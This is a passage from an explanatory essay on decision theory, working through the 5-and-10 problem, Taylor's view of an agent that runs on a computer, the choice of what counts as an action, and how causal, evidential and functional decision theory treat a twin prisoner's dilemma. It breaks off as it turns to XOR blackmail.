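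Some philosophers think that counterfactuals are strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives an example in which transitivity sounds reasonable: if someone flipped the switch up, the light would be on, and if the light were on, I would be able to see, so if someone flipped the switch up, I would be able to see. On the strict view, the apparent counterexamples change which possibilities we are considering. Once we take Smith's death seriously as a possibility, we should no longer accept that he would retire if Brown won. This debate is still open, but it makes little difference to what the agent has to check. The agent must make sure that its wiring premise holds in every situation under consideration, including the one with the mug, if counterfactuals are strict, or in the situations where it selects the 5 itself if they are not.

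A third approach uses causal models, in which equations state how each variable depends on others. To find out what would happen if P were true, we set P to true, cut it off from its usual causes and use the equations to work out everything that depends on it. If we set C's output to "pick up the 5" in this way, the mug stays where it is, so the wiring premise is false from the start and the case is no longer a counterexample. The chain could still fail if the agent's selection affected the bills by a route that bypassed C's output, for instance by triggering a second arm that took the 5 away.

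*Team semantics for interventionist counterfactuals and causal dependence* (2017) sets out a rule that causal models obey, which Galles and Pearl call composition. If setting one variable would give a second variable some value, then also setting the second variable to that value changes no other variable. Suppose that selecting the 5 would make C output "pick up the 5", and that the hand would hold the 5 if we set both the selection and the output. By composition, the hand would also hold the 5 if we set only the selection. This is cautious transitivity again, and it takes the second arm into account because the premise about the hand includes the selection.

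Conditional probabilities don't chain either. Suppose that C's log contains 1,000 cases of "pick up the 5". The technician caused 999 of them, always with the mug out of the way, and the hand got the bill every time. The agent caused the remaining one, and the hand hit the mug. Going by these frequencies:

- The probability that C outputs "pick up the 5", given that the agent selects it, is 1.
- The probability that the hand holds the 5, given that C outputs "pick up the 5", is 0.999.
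- The probability that the hand holds the 5, given that the agent selects it, is 0.

It can get even worse. Gilio, Pfeifer and Sanfilippo (2015), in *Transitive reasoning with imprecise probabilities*, note that even if both premises have a probability of exactly 1, the conclusion can have any probability from 0 to 1. They also work out what would restore the inference. Let *y* be the probability of the output given the selection, *x* the probability that the hand holds the bill given the output, and *t* the probability that the agent selects the 5, given that either the agent selects it or C outputs it. (This *t* is a probability, not the time in the derivation.) When *t* is above zero, the probability that the hand holds the 5, given that the agent selects it, is at least

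*xy* − (1 − *t*)(1 − *x*)/*t*,

or zero if this is negative. In the log, *t* is 0.001 and the bound is 0, so the agent has no guarantee at all. If the agent had caused half of the outputs, the bound would be 0.998. If it had caused all of them, *t* would be 1 and the bound would be *xy*, or 0.999. When both premises are certain, any *t* above zero makes the conclusion certain.

This result is useful for an agent that is sure it will take the 10. With ordinary conditional probabilities, such an agent gets 0/0 when it asks what would follow from taking the 5. Gilio and colleagues work in a framework where a conditional probability can have a value even if its condition has probability zero. In that framework, *t* is the probability that the agent selects the 5 given that "pick up the 5" appears as a selection or an output, which is different from the probability that it selects the 5 at all.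 An agent that is certain it runs on C, and certain that nothing else can trigger C's output, can therefore set *t* to 1 however sure it is of taking the 10. It still needs a reason to hold the wiring premise for the bill it won't take.

### Crossed wires

So far, each output has made the hand take the bill it names. Now suppose the agent knows that someone has crossed the wires between C and the motor, so that "pick up the 10" makes the hand take the 5 and "pick up the 5" makes it take the 10.

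| Wires | Agent selects | C outputs | Hand holds | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | pick up the 5 | pick up the 5 | the 5 | 5 |
| Straight | pick up the 10 | pick up the 10 | the 10 | 10 |
| Crossed | pick up the 5 | pick up the 5 | the 10 | 10 |
| Crossed | pick up the 10 | pick up the 10 | the 5 | 5 |

The matching premises are the same as before, since the agent still runs on C. Only the wiring premises have changed. The agent now derives "if I select 'pick up the 5', I then receive a reward of 10", so under subjective implication decision theory it should select "pick up the 5". The names of the actions don't determine their rewards, so an agent that selected "pick up the 10" because of the number in its name would receive 5 dollars.

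If the agent doesn't know about the crossing, it selects "pick up the 10" and finds the 5 in its hand. One of its premises must be false, and it can find out which by reading the log. If C's output was "pick up the 10", the output matched the agent's selection, so the wiring is at fault. If C's output was "pick up the 5", the agent doesn't run on C, at least under the interpretation of C's signals it has been using. This is a practical advantage of deriving the belief about the bill in two steps. An agent that only believed "if I pick up the 10, I get 10" would learn that it was wrong, but not where to look for the reason.

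The agent might also suspect that the wires are crossed without being sure. Let *c* be the probability it assigns to a crossing, and suppose that it compares expected rewards. Selecting "pick up the 10" has an expected reward of 10(1 − *c*) + 5*c* = 10 − 5*c*, and selecting "pick up the 5" has an expected reward of 5(1 − *c*) + 10*c* = 5 + 5*c*. The two are equal when *c* is one half, so the agent should select "pick up the 10" if *c* is lower than that and "pick up the 5" if *c* is higher.

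If there is also a warning lamp that lights up whenever the wires are crossed, the best policy is to select "pick up the 5" when the lamp is on and "pick up the 10" when it is off. This policy brings a reward of 10 either way. No fixed choice does as well unless the agent already knows how the wires run, so here the agent gains by ranking whole policies.

### When the agent is not sure that it runs on C

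Doubts about running on C have a different effect from doubts about the wiring. The following calculation is an illustration and is not part of Taylor's account. The wires are straight. Let *q* be the agent's credence that it runs on C, and let *a* be the chance that the hand's grip succeeds, which for now is the same for both bills. If the grip fails, the reward is 0. If the agent doesn't run on C, then C's output is independent of what the agent selects, and the expected reward is some amount *R* whichever bill the agent chooses. The expected rewards are:

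- Selecting the 10: 10*aq* + (1 − *q*)*R*
- Selecting the 5: 5*aq* + (1 − *q*)*R*

The terms with *R* cancel when we subtract, so selecting the 10 is worth 5*aq* more than selecting the 5. With *q* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.95, the difference is 4.275. For example, suppose that if the agent doesn't run on C, C always outputs "pick up the 10". Then *R* is 9.5, selecting the 10 is worth 9.5 and selecting the 5 is worth 5.225, which again gives a difference of 4.275.

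Doubt therefore shrinks the margin without changing the ranking. Even if the agent is only 1 per cent confident that it runs on C, the 10 leads by almost 5 cents. If the agent doesn't run on C, its choice makes no difference to which bill the hand takes, so it may as well choose as if it did. The agent lacks a reason to prefer one bill over the other only when *q* or *a* is exactly zero.

The ranking is this robust only because of the assumption of independence. Suppose that the agent also has a credence *s* that C always outputs the opposite of what it selects. The lead of the 10 is then 5*a*(*q* − *s*), so the agent should select the 5 if *s* is greater than *q*. A suspicion that its selections work backwards, whether because of crossed wires or because of C itself, could therefore change the agent's choice, but a suspicion that they have no effect could not.

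The grip can also change which bill the agent should take, if it is more reliable for one bill than for the other. Let the chances of gripping the 5 and the 10 be *a*₅ and *a*₁₀. Taking the 10 is better if 10*a*₁₀*q* is greater than 5*a*₅*q*. The credence *q* cancels as long as it is above zero, so *a*₁₀ must be more than half of *a*₅. Suppose the 10 is at the far edge of the table, where the hand can grip it 45 per cent of the time, and the 5 is within reach, where the hand succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Half of 95 per cent is 47.5 per cent, which is more than 45 per cent, so the agent should take the 5.

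An agent can also calculate a limit on how much doubt builds up along the chain. In Adams's logic of conditionals, an inference is valid when the uncertainty of its conclusion never exceeds the sum of the uncertainties of its premises, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Cautious transitivity is valid in this sense. If the agent is 90 per cent sure of the matching premise and 95 per cent sure of the wiring premise, the uncertainties are 0.10 and 0.05, so it can be at least 85 per cent sure that the hand will hold the bill it selects. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a slightly higher minimum of 85.5 per cent.

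All these calculations use expected reward, which isn't part of Taylor's rule. She admits that the rule is ambiguous when the agent has only partial knowledge. For example, if the grip sometimes fails, the agent's beliefs imply only that selecting the 10 brings 10 or nothing, and that selecting the 5 brings 5 or nothing. The rule doesn't specify how to compare these prospects.

Expected reward is the obvious addition, but it requires a probability for "if I select the 10, I get 10", and there are two ways to understand that probability. They can give very different answers, as shown by an example from the philosopher Dorothy Edgington, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats. You draw one straw from a stack of 100, of which 90 are 10 cm long, one is 11 cm and nine are 20 cm. How likely is it that if your straw is longer than 10 cm, it is shorter than 15 cm? As a conditional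 probability, the answer is 1 in 10, because only one of the ten longer straws is shorter than 15 cm. On Stalnaker's theory, the answer is 91 in 100. The conditional is true if you draw the 11 cm straw, and it also counts as true if you draw one of the 90 short straws, because the closest situation in which your straw is longer than 10 cm is then one in which it is 11 cm long.

The two readings agree about the bills as long as the agent's choice is not evidence about how well the hand works. Suppose instead that the motor is weak on some days, that a weak motor grips both bills equally badly, and that the agent tends to select the 10 on those days. The grip succeeds 40 per cent of the time when the agent selects the 10 and 95 per cent of the time when it selects the 5. If the agent uses these conditional probabilities, the 10 is worth 4 and the 5 is worth 4.75, so it takes the 5. If it compares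 what each choice would bring with the motor as it is today, the 10 is worth twice as much as the 5, however weak the motor is. Taylor doesn't choose between these readings. Conditional probability better matches an agent that pays the blackmailer, but the other reading leads to the better choice of bill.

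## Why count the computer's output as the action, and not the hand's movement or the program?

Several events between the agent's choice and the reward might be called "taking the 10". C runs a program that, given these inputs, returns the value "pick up the 10". C therefore sends a signal to the motor, and the hand closes on the bill.

| Candidate for the action | Does the agent control it? | Can it fail after the choice? | Where is it? |
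|---|---|---|---|
| The hand closes on a bill | Only with the help of wires and a motor | Yes, if the hand slips or the wires are crossed | At the table |
| C outputs a signal at *t* | Yes, if the agent runs on C | Only if C stops matching the agent | On the wire to the motor |
| The program returns a value | Only if choosing counts as settling what the program returns | No, but the machine may not deliver it | Nowhere in particular |

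What counts as the action matters because an agent rates each option by assuming it takes that option. The agent therefore ignores the possibility that anything included in the option's description might not happen.

### The hand

Schwarz (2020) asks in *Objects of Choice* how an agent has to describe its available acts before it can sensibly compare them. He starts from the ordinary idea that your options are the things you can do. If you fall out of a helicopter, you will hit the ground whatever you believe or want, but whether you turn left or right at a junction on a hike depends on your beliefs and desires. So Schwarz says, roughly, that you can do something if some decision would bring it about and you would make that decision if your beliefs or desires were suitably different. Holding the 5 and holding the 10 both pass this test.

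Bodily movements still make poor options. Suppose you find a shrub whose berries could be blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries. They are in fact blueberries, so you can eat a blueberry. But rating "eat a blueberry" as an option assumes that the berry is a blueberry, so the calculation ignores the risk of poison. Rating "raise an arm" likewise assumes that you are not paralysed, so your wish not to be paralysed would give you a reason to raise it, which is absurd.

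Counting the hand's grip as the action can lead to the same error. In the earlier example, the hand grips the distant 10 only 45 per cent of the time, against 95 per cent for the 5. "The hand holds the 10" is worth 10 and "the hand holds the 5" is worth 5, because each description assumes that the grip succeeds. The signals that start the two movements are worth 4.5 and 4.75. An agent that counts the grip as its action will therefore reach for the 10 and get 25 cents less on average than if it had reached for the 5.

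Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, argues from a similar case. Two levers each pay 100 dollars, but one may jam. "Pull this lever" gets the same rating for both, though you should obviously pull the one that can't jam. Even a 1 per cent chance of jamming is enough reason to choose the other lever, so Mullen concludes that an agent must be certain it can carry out each of its options.

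He also objects that the same movements can follow from different decisions, even if nothing can jam. In one of his examples, Harry has to make two pulls, each on lever *a* or lever *b*. If he pulls *b* first, *a* is disabled and he neither gains nor loses anything. If he pulls *a* first, he learns which of two equally likely situations he is in. In the good one, pulling *a* again wins 100 dollars and pulling *b* wins nothing. In the bad one, pulling *a* again loses 240 dollars and pulling *b* loses 230.

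Harry should play safe and pull *b* twice. If he committed himself to pulling *a* twice, he could expect

½ × 100 − ½ × 240 = −70 dollars.

But suppose Harry is sure that if he pulls *a* first, he will wait for the news and then pull whichever lever is better. He will then pull *a* twice only in the good situation, so if he pulls *a* twice, he wins 100 dollars. An evidential agent that rates pairs of movements will therefore choose the pair that Harry should avoid. This mistake is less likely with a single grab at a bill, because there is no second movement to decide on later.

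### The output

Schwarz starts his own proposal with a robot whose decision module sends a command to the motors when it works out that moving left would be useful. The robot gives a probability of 0.2 to being stopped by an obstacle, such as a slippery floor or a glass wall. "Move left" is then no better as an option than "eat a blueberry". The philosopher Richard Jeffrey suggested that an agent chooses a spread of probabilities, which here would be 0.8 for moving left and 0.2 for staying put. Schwarz thinks this is partly right, but asks where the numbers come from, since they change whenever the robot learns more about the floor. The robot can work them out if it treats the command itself as the option and learns from experience what the command tends to do under different conditions. Designers of artificial agents usually do roughly this, and Schwarz thinks we should understand all rational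 choice in the same way.

C's output at *t* is a motor command of this kind. Once C has sent it, a mug in the way, a weak motor or a distant bill cannot change it. It has a time and a place, and C's log records it. Commands can also be as fine-grained as the machinery allows. Jeffrey's example of an experienced marksman shows why this is useful. The marksman adjusts his aim to the wind and the quality of his rifle, and so controls thousands of slightly different settings of his joints, though he could not describe any of them.

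Mullen also places an agent's options earlier than the hand's movement, at the decision. He argues that, in the usual case, an agent's options are the decisions that it is certain it can make. Brian Hedden had argued that which decisions you can make depends only on your own mental state, which you know. Mullen rejects both parts of this argument. Something outside your mind can prevent a decision, such as a demon that strikes you down just as you are about to make it. People can also be wrong about their own minds, like a smoker who is certain that he can decide to stop but is too addicted to make that decision.

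Mullen therefore requires only certainty, which may be mistaken, and adds that an agent ought to do as much as it can of its best option. Suppose the agent is certain that it can select the 10, but a fault would shut C down before the agent could make the decision. On Mullen's view, there is then nothing that the agent ought to do, not even take the 5.

An agent that merely suspects such a fault is harder to deal with. In Mullen's example, Brenda thinks there is a 50% chance that a demon will kill her when she is about to decide to ford a creek. "Decide to ford the creek" describes her option badly because it assumes that the demon lets her decide. Mullen replaces it with the conditional "if Brenda were able to decide to ford the creek, she would." This can be true even if the demon kills her, so its rating includes the danger. Schwarz prefers to restrict decision theory to agents that have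 full control over their decisions, and admits that this sets aside possible counterexamples.

Treating options as decisions has a counterintuitive consequence, which Mullen accepts. In another of his examples, Harry knows that one box contains £1,000 and another £5,000. He decides to open the second, but absent-mindedly opens the first. Most people would say he blundered, but if options are decisions, Harry has done everything he rationally ought to do. This verdict sounds more plausible for an agent whose wires are crossed without its knowledge. The agent selects the 10 and ends up with the 5, but has made no mistake in choosing.

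### The program

The program's return value follows logically from its source code and input, so nothing can go wrong with it after the choice. But an abstract program does not move anything. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* divides a physical agent into a program and an architecture, the machinery that runs it. At each time step, the architecture takes the program, the current internal state and the latest percept, and produces a new internal state and an action. It can execute only a finite number of instructions per step.

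The same program can lead to different actions at *t* on different machines. If comparing the bills takes a million instructions and C executes a thousand per step, the hand will still be waiting long after a faster machine would have taken the 10. A memory fault could also make C send "pick up the 5" although its program, run correctly, returns "pick up the 10". In both cases, C's signal determines what the hand does. To predict what the hand will do, an agent needs to know what C outputs, and knowing what the program returns helps only to the extent that C outputs it.

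### A match, not an identity

Strictly speaking, Taylor doesn't count C's output as the agent's action either. The agent believes that its action always matches C's output, but it doesn't believe that it is C or the computation C carries out.

Taylor counts the output as the action because of the order in which she explains things. As she describes them, the main competing theories start with physics, use counterfactuals about physics to define an action's consequences, and define an agent as something that maximises expected utility over those consequences. Taylor instead starts with the agent's observations and actions, and uses them to define first consequences and then physical laws. Wires and signals enter only at the last stage, as things the agent has conjectures about, so they can't be what she means by "action" at the start.

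Schwarz makes a similar division without reversing anything. He distinguishes the control state X, a physical state that steers the body, from X\*, an item in the agent's own probability model. When deliberation settles on X\*, the agent becomes certain of X\*, and a reliable mechanism brings about X. X\* doesn't describe X. For example, deciding to raise your arm doesn't make you certain of anything about your neurons. X\* is logically independent of every ordinary claim about the world, and the agent has to learn from experience that choosing it tends to go with, say, moving left.

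In the 5-and-10 problem, X\* corresponds to "I select 'pick up the 10'" and X to the signal on the wire. Schwarz builds the link between them into the agent's machinery, so the agent needs no belief about it. For Taylor, the link is a belief that the agent could disprove by checking the log. Schwarz's X\* is also a device in a mathematical model, whereas Taylor treats the agent's action as real.

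Distinguishing the agent's selection from C's output is useful when the agent has doubts about C. Suppose C always sends the matching output when the agent selects the 5, but only 40 per cent of the time when it selects the 10. Otherwise C sends nothing, and the reward is 0. The hand never slips. If the agent treats C's outputs as its options, it compares rewards of 10 and 5 and selects the 10. If it treats its own selections as its options, it compares expected rewards of 4 and 5 and selects the 5, which is right. Like a lever that can jam, the output is something the agent can try and fail to produce. C's output can therefore count as the action only if the agent is certain that it will match the selection, as Taylor assumes.

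### The agent as a computation

Taylor rejects the view that the agent is a computation, because the agent would then have to imagine changing a logical fact to consider another action. Kosoy and Appel (2021) formalize this kind of view in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* and also try to tell the agent where it is in the world.

One objection to models that divide the universe into an agent and an environment is that physics contains no such division. An agent with such a model needs bridge hypotheses, which can be hard to learn. Adding an *n*-digit password to a game makes the game's description only slightly longer, but the number of guesses an agent needs to find the password grows exponentially with *n*.

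In their theory, a hypothesis specifies which combinations of program outputs and physical states are possible, and an operation called the *bridge transform* determines from this which computations the universe runs. In a simplified version with the two bills, suppose a hypothesis allows only two combinations: the program returns "5" and the 5 is gone, or it returns "10" and the 10 is gone. If the 10 is gone, the program can't have returned "5". The state of the table depends on the program's output, so the universe counts as running the program. If the hypothesis also allowed the two mixed combinations, the missing 10 would be compatible with either output, and the universe might not be running the program. The agent finds itself by asking where, and on which inputs, the universe runs the agent's source code.

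Counting the output as the action works only if the agent is uncertain about its own output. If it were certain that the program returns "10", no physical state could be compatible with any other output, and the universe would count as running the program whatever happened. Kosoy and Appel compare this to asking whether the universe is running 2 + 2, to which the answer is always yes. They therefore give the agent *Knightian* uncertainty about its own behaviour, meaning uncertainty that it does not express as a single probability distribution.

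So a program can have a location after all, and the agent can find it without starting, as Taylor's agent does, with a belief about which computer is its own. But the theory restricts what the agent can want. Its preferences may depend only on what programs output and which computations the universe runs, and they must obey a *monotonicity principle*, which says that running more computations can never make a universe worse. For example, a selfish agent that may find itself in a red room or a green room must rate a universe with both experiences at least as highly as a universe with only one, and must put a universe with neither at the bottom. It can prefer green to red, so presumably it could also prefer a reward of 10 to a reward of 5, but it cannot regard anything as worse than death. Kosoy calls this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and says that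 every solution she knows of requires accepting something philosophically strange.

Taylor's account avoids this restriction because it covers less. It seems preferable for a problem with only two bills and one arm, provided it makes sense to separate the agent from its computer.

### Two causes for one movement

If the agent's action and C's output both move the bill, the movement seems to have more causes than it needs. Taylor discusses this as a dilemma that critics have raised for other views of the mind. When something mental, like an action, causes something physical, either the mental thing is itself physical, or physical events don't have purely physical causes. Either option appears to conflict with her view, since she holds that the agent is distinct from C and that C obeys physical laws.

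Her reply starts from what "cause" means to an agent, which is something that it could test by acting. To test whether C's output at *t* moves the bill, the agent needs some way to set that output. It could simply select an action at *t*, but that would not separate C's contribution from its own. To separate them it has to act at an earlier time *u*, for example by attaching a circuit that will override C's output at *t*. With working wires and a reliable hand, the possibilities are:

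| Decision at *u* | Selection at *t* | C's output at *t* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave C alone | pick up the 5 | pick up the 5 | 5 |
| Leave C alone | pick up the 10 | pick up the 10 | 10 |
| Fix the output at "pick up the 5" | pick up the 5 | pick up the 5 | 5 |
| Fix the output at "pick up the 5" | pick up the 10 | pick up the 5 | 5 |
| Fix the output at "pick up the 10" | pick up the 5 | pick up the 10 | 10 |
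| Fix the output at "pick up the 10" | pick up the 10 | pick up the 10 | 10 |

If the agent leaves C alone, its selection at *t* determines the output. If it attaches the circuit, its decision at *u* determines the output, and its later selection has no influence even if the two agree. The agent can't do both, so only one of these choices determines which bill it takes.

The example requires a small change to the definition of running on C. The definition covers every policy, so the match fails if the agent could attach the circuit, even if it never does. Taylor therefore says that the agent effectively runs on C "with one exception". This is enough for the 5-and-10 problem, because the agent can take either bill without tampering with C.

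A more serious gap is that the example does not show how the agent's choice relates to C's tape and internal state. C's output at *t* also follows from their condition a moment earlier, but the override circuit bypasses them. Suppose that instead of attaching a circuit, the agent edits C's tape at *u* so that C will output "pick up the 5". If the agent can still select the 10 at *t*, its action can differ from C's output, and the edit is just another override. If the edit also leads the agent to select the 5, the two still match, and the decisions to edit the tape and to take the 5 both contribute to the output. These decisions don't compete, because the first works through the second, as when you set an alarm at night and get up when it rings. But then the agent could no longer adopt the policy of editing the tape and taking the 10 anyway, so a physical change has altered the set of possible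 policies, which Taylor takes as given.

Whether her reply succeeds depends on what counts as a cause. If a cause is anything an agent could vary to make a difference, as she proposes, then she has shown that the two causes do not conflict. Causal models in the style of Judea Pearl also define causes through interventions, so her proposal is not unusual. But someone who thinks a cause is whatever physically produces its effect will say that C's earlier state produced the signal and that the agent's selection contributed nothing, and the override case gives them no reason to change their mind.

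### Is the agent an idle extra?

The same critic can also ask why there should be an agent at all. A full description of C, the wires, the hand and the bills would explain where each bill ends up. An agent that accompanies these events without affecting them would be *epiphenomenal*, and we could leave it out.

Taylor answers that a physical theory is meant to explain observations, using hypotheses that an agent could refute by acting and observing. A theory with no observations in it leaves out what it should explain. Most people who reject the idea of an agent still believe in scientific observation, but science also involves doing things, such as setting up a test, so Taylor counts a scientific process as an agent in her sense. She argues that without agents, it is hard to say why anyone should believe physics, or what it means for a physical hypothesis to be true.

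This answer works well against someone who denies that there are observers, but less well against someone who accepts observers and thinks they are physical. Drescher calls a deterministic machine a "choice machine" if we can make sense of its actions as means to its goals, for example by asking whether another action would have served them better. By that standard, C itself could be a chooser, and a laboratory full of such machines could test hypotheses. Taylor concedes that she and Drescher would probably predict the same experimental results. She uses her agent to explain what words like "cause" and "possible" mean, and a physicalist may explain them differently.

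The derivation about the two bills requires less than Taylor claims. The agent has to consider selecting the 5 and selecting the 10, although C's log will contain only one of them, and connect each selection with an output. Schwarz's robot is entirely physical and can do this because its model has an entry for each command. Being able to test whether the agent's selections match C's outputs doesn't show that the agent and C are two things. Astronomers could track the morning star and the evening star separately and compare their records, even though both are Venus. Similarly, an agent that believes it is nothing more than C can keep "I select" and "C outputs" as separate entries in its model, check one against the other, and take the 10.

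## What changes when a second, identical computer affects the reward?

With one computer and two bills, agents that follow causal, evidential or functional decision theory all take the 10. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) states that the three theories agree in general if everything that correlates with the agent's action does so because the action causes it. The weak motor in the earlier example violated this condition, since the motor tended to be weak on the days when the agent selected the 10. A second computer that always does what C does also violates it, and the agent's choice then depends on what it considers its action to be.

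### Two computers and one choice

Taylor next considers a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agent believes that it runs on C. A second computer, C′, has the same initial state as C and follows the same rules. Each computer outputs "cooperate" or "defect". The agent receives 10 if C′ cooperates, plus 1 if C defects.

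| C outputs | C′ outputs | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | 10 |
| cooperate | defect | 0 |
| defect | cooperate | 11 |
| defect | defect | 1 |

As with the bills, "I run on C" gives the agent the beliefs "if I cooperate, C cooperates" and "if I defect, C defects". Neither mentions C′, so the agent has to use what it believes about the two machines. At the first step they are in the same state and receive the same input, so they produce the same output and move to the same next state. The same goes for every later step for as long as their inputs agree. Taylor assumes that the inputs agree until the reward arrives, which is after the choice. The agent can therefore reason:

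1. If I cooperate, C cooperates.
2. If C cooperates, C′ cooperates.
3. Therefore, if I cooperate, both cooperate and I receive 10.

By the same steps, the agent concludes that if it defects, both computers defect and it receives 1. It compares 10 with 1 and cooperates. It doesn't consider the rewards of 0 and 11 because it believes no policy it could adopt would produce them.

The agent could test the second premise by comparing the two machines' logs. But even a small difference in what the machines observe can make the premise false. If C's camera faced a sign reading "room 1" and C′'s camera faced one reading "room 2", the inputs would differ from the start, and identical machinery would no longer guarantee identical outputs. The agent would then have to know whether the sign affects the program's output.

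### Does the agent run on C′ too?

Under Taylor's definition, an agent can effectively run on several computers, but only if observations and actions match at every time. She mentions that C′ may receive a different reward. Suppose C′ always receives 0. When the agent cooperates, it observes 10 while C′'s input is 0, so it does not effectively run on C′, and the two may also act differently from then on. If C′ instead gets its reward by the same rule with the roles swapped, both receive 10 or both receive 1. Their logs then continue to match, and the agent effectively runs on both.

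The agent cooperates in either case, since C′ only has to match it at the moment of choice. Under the current definition, whether the agent runs on C′ depends on what C′ observes after the choice, which is a little odd. A definition that covered only the times up to the choice would suit this problem better, and the derivation would stay the same.

### Changing C's output or changing "my action"

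People usually apply causal decision theory by treating C's output as the action. The agent imagines setting that output while everything the output doesn't affect stays the same. C′ is a separate machine, so its output stays fixed. Defecting brings 11 instead of 10 if C′ cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if C′ defects, so it is better by 1 either way. Taylor's agent instead varies "my action", and it believes that both computers' outputs follow from that action.

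*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes an experiment that would measure the causal quantities. An experimenter finds agents similar to you, assigns each an action at random, and records the rewards. The experimenter has to be outside the system, so that nothing in it could have foreseen the assignment. The technician with her button meets this condition. If she forces C to output "defect", C′ carries on as before, and the agent gains 1.

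The causal figures are therefore correct about the button. But the agent has no button, and whatever reasoning leads it to select "defect" is also going on in C′. A causal decision theorist can reply that the agent doesn't control C′'s output, so an agent that cooperates has given up 1 for nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this kind of complaint to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. If the machines are identical, Yudkowsky and Soares's answer seems right about what the agent will receive, but it doesn't settle whether the agent *influences* C′.

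Taylor's account makes that last question awkward. She defines causes through what an agent could test by acting, and an agent could test "if I cooperate, C′ cooperates" just as well as "if I strike the match, it lights." The agent's choice then counts as a cause of what happens in a sealed room that no signal from the agent can reach. Taylor could accept this, but "cause" would cover more than most people mean by it.

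### The causal and evidential calculations

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, give a model in which the disagreement comes down to a single term. They call the model physicalistic because the environment contains the agent. The environment has a hidden state *s*, which may influence both the agent's action *a* and what the agent then observes, the percept *e*. The probabilities factor as

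P(*s*, *a*, *e*) = P(*s*) · P(*a* | *s*) · P(*e* | *s*, *a*).

Each percept has a utility *u*(*e*). The two theories value an action as follows:

- Evidential: Σₛ P(*s* | *a*) Σₑ P(*e* | *s*, *a*) *u*(*e*)
- Causal: Σₛ P(*s*) Σₑ P(*e* | *s*, *a*) *u*(*e*)

An evidential agent treats the action it is considering as evidence about the hidden state, and a causal agent does not. If only one hidden state is possible, the action can't provide any new information about it, so the two agents' formulas agree. Both formulas then assign the two bills values of 5 and 10.

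The twin case fits the model of Everitt and colleagues, though they do not work it out. Let *s* be the output that C′ will give, with each output equally likely beforehand, and let ε be the probability that C and C′ give different outputs. The evidential value of cooperating is 10(1 − ε), and that of defecting is 10ε + 1. With ε = 0.01, these are 9.9 and 1.1. Cooperating has the higher evidential value as long as ε is below 0.45, so it can be the better choice even if the two computers often differ. The causal values are 5 for cooperating and 6 for defecting, whatever ε is.

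An exact twin would have ε = 0, which Everitt and colleagues rule out by requiring every action to have nonzero probability in every hidden state, since an agent can't condition on an action it considers impossible. As ε shrinks, the evidential values approach Taylor's figures of 10 and 1.

The causal values also depend on a modelling choice. Everitt and colleagues show that any such model can be rewritten with a single hidden state without changing the probabilities of actions and percepts. In the twin case, C′'s output then becomes part of how the environment responds to the action, and the causal values become 9.9 and 1.1, so the causal agent now cooperates. They report that there is no general principle for deciding which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state. The usual causal verdict depends on putting C′'s output there, which is natural if the action is the signal on C's wire but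 much less natural if the action is something that both machines' outputs follow.

They also concede that their causal graphs leave out the logical connection between an agent and an opponent with the same source code. In the calculation above, ε represents that connection as an ordinary correlation.

### Why cooperate?

Two other theories are meant to represent the logical connection itself. According to *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, an agent using timeless decision theory chooses as though it also controlled the output of every other instance and simulation of its computation, including C′. The longer treatment, *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010), presents this as an extension of decision theory over causal networks.

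Functional decision theory, its successor, has an agent ask which output of its decision function would have the best results. Two machines that compute the same function "subjunctively depend" on it, as two calculators do when they add the same numbers. MacDermott and colleagues point out that "changing my policy" is ambiguous in the twin case. It could mean changing what the source code compiles to only on this machine, or everywhere, which would also change the twin. Functional decision theory uses the second meaning.

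In the table, *p* is the probability that C′ cooperates, and the machines match exactly.

| Theory | What the agent considers | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | a change in C's output, with C′ fixed | 10*p* | 10*p* + 1 |
| Evidential | what its action is evidence for | 10 | 1 |
| Timeless and functional | a change in the output of the shared computation | 10 | 1 |
| Taylor's | what its beliefs imply about each action | 10 | 1 |

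Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory way to infer subjunctive dependence from observation, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Taylor's agent has an easier task because it needs only a testable belief that C and C′ are alike.

Functional decision theory draws a distinction that Taylor's rule lacks. Everitt and colleagues describe a parasite that makes people fond of cats. Petting a kitten is worth 1 and having the parasite is worth −10. Half of all people have the parasite, and 80 per cent of them pet the kitten, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. Under evidential theory, petting is worth −7 and refraining −2, so the agent refrains, even though petting doesn't give anyone the parasite. Under causal theory, petting is worth −4 and refraining −5, so the agent pets the kitten. Functional theory should give the same answer as causal theory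 here, because the parasite doesn't compute anyone's decision.

Taylor's rule gives no answer in the case as stated, because a correlation of 80 per cent doesn't imply anything about this agent. But suppose the agent believed "I will pet the kitten if and only if I have the parasite". Not petting the kitten would then imply that the agent doesn't have the parasite, so it wouldn't pet the kitten. The agent could refute this belief by petting the kitten and taking a test, so the belief is as falsifiable as the one about C′. The agent has much better grounds for the belief about C′, which follows from how the machines work, but Taylor's rule depends only on what the beliefs imply, not on the grounds for them.

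Taylor separates the agent's selection from C's output, which also helps in another problem. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a choice between 1 dollar and 100 dollars, with a tiny chance that a cosmic ray makes the agent do the opposite of what it otherwise would. If that happens, the agent must pay 1,000 dollars for a medical check-up. An evidential agent that almost always takes the 1 dollar will regard taking the 100 as a sign of a cosmic ray, expect to lose 900 dollars by it, and so take the 1. If the ray acts on C's output, an agent in Taylor's position can avoid this, because its *selecting* "take the 100" is not a sign of a ray, even though C's outputting it may be.

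### Paying the blackmailer

Taylor said that her agent pays in XOR blackmail, the problem with the termites. In the same exchange, she wrote that she was no longer clear how evidential and timeless decision theory differ, except that evidential theory can run into trouble when an agent is sure of its own action.

The case comes from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). In their version, an artificial agent trades shares and assigns a 0.4 per cent probability to a scandal that would cost it 150 million dollars. The blackmailer is an honest researcher with access to the agent's source code. If he predicts the agent by running that code, the computer he runs it on is a C′.

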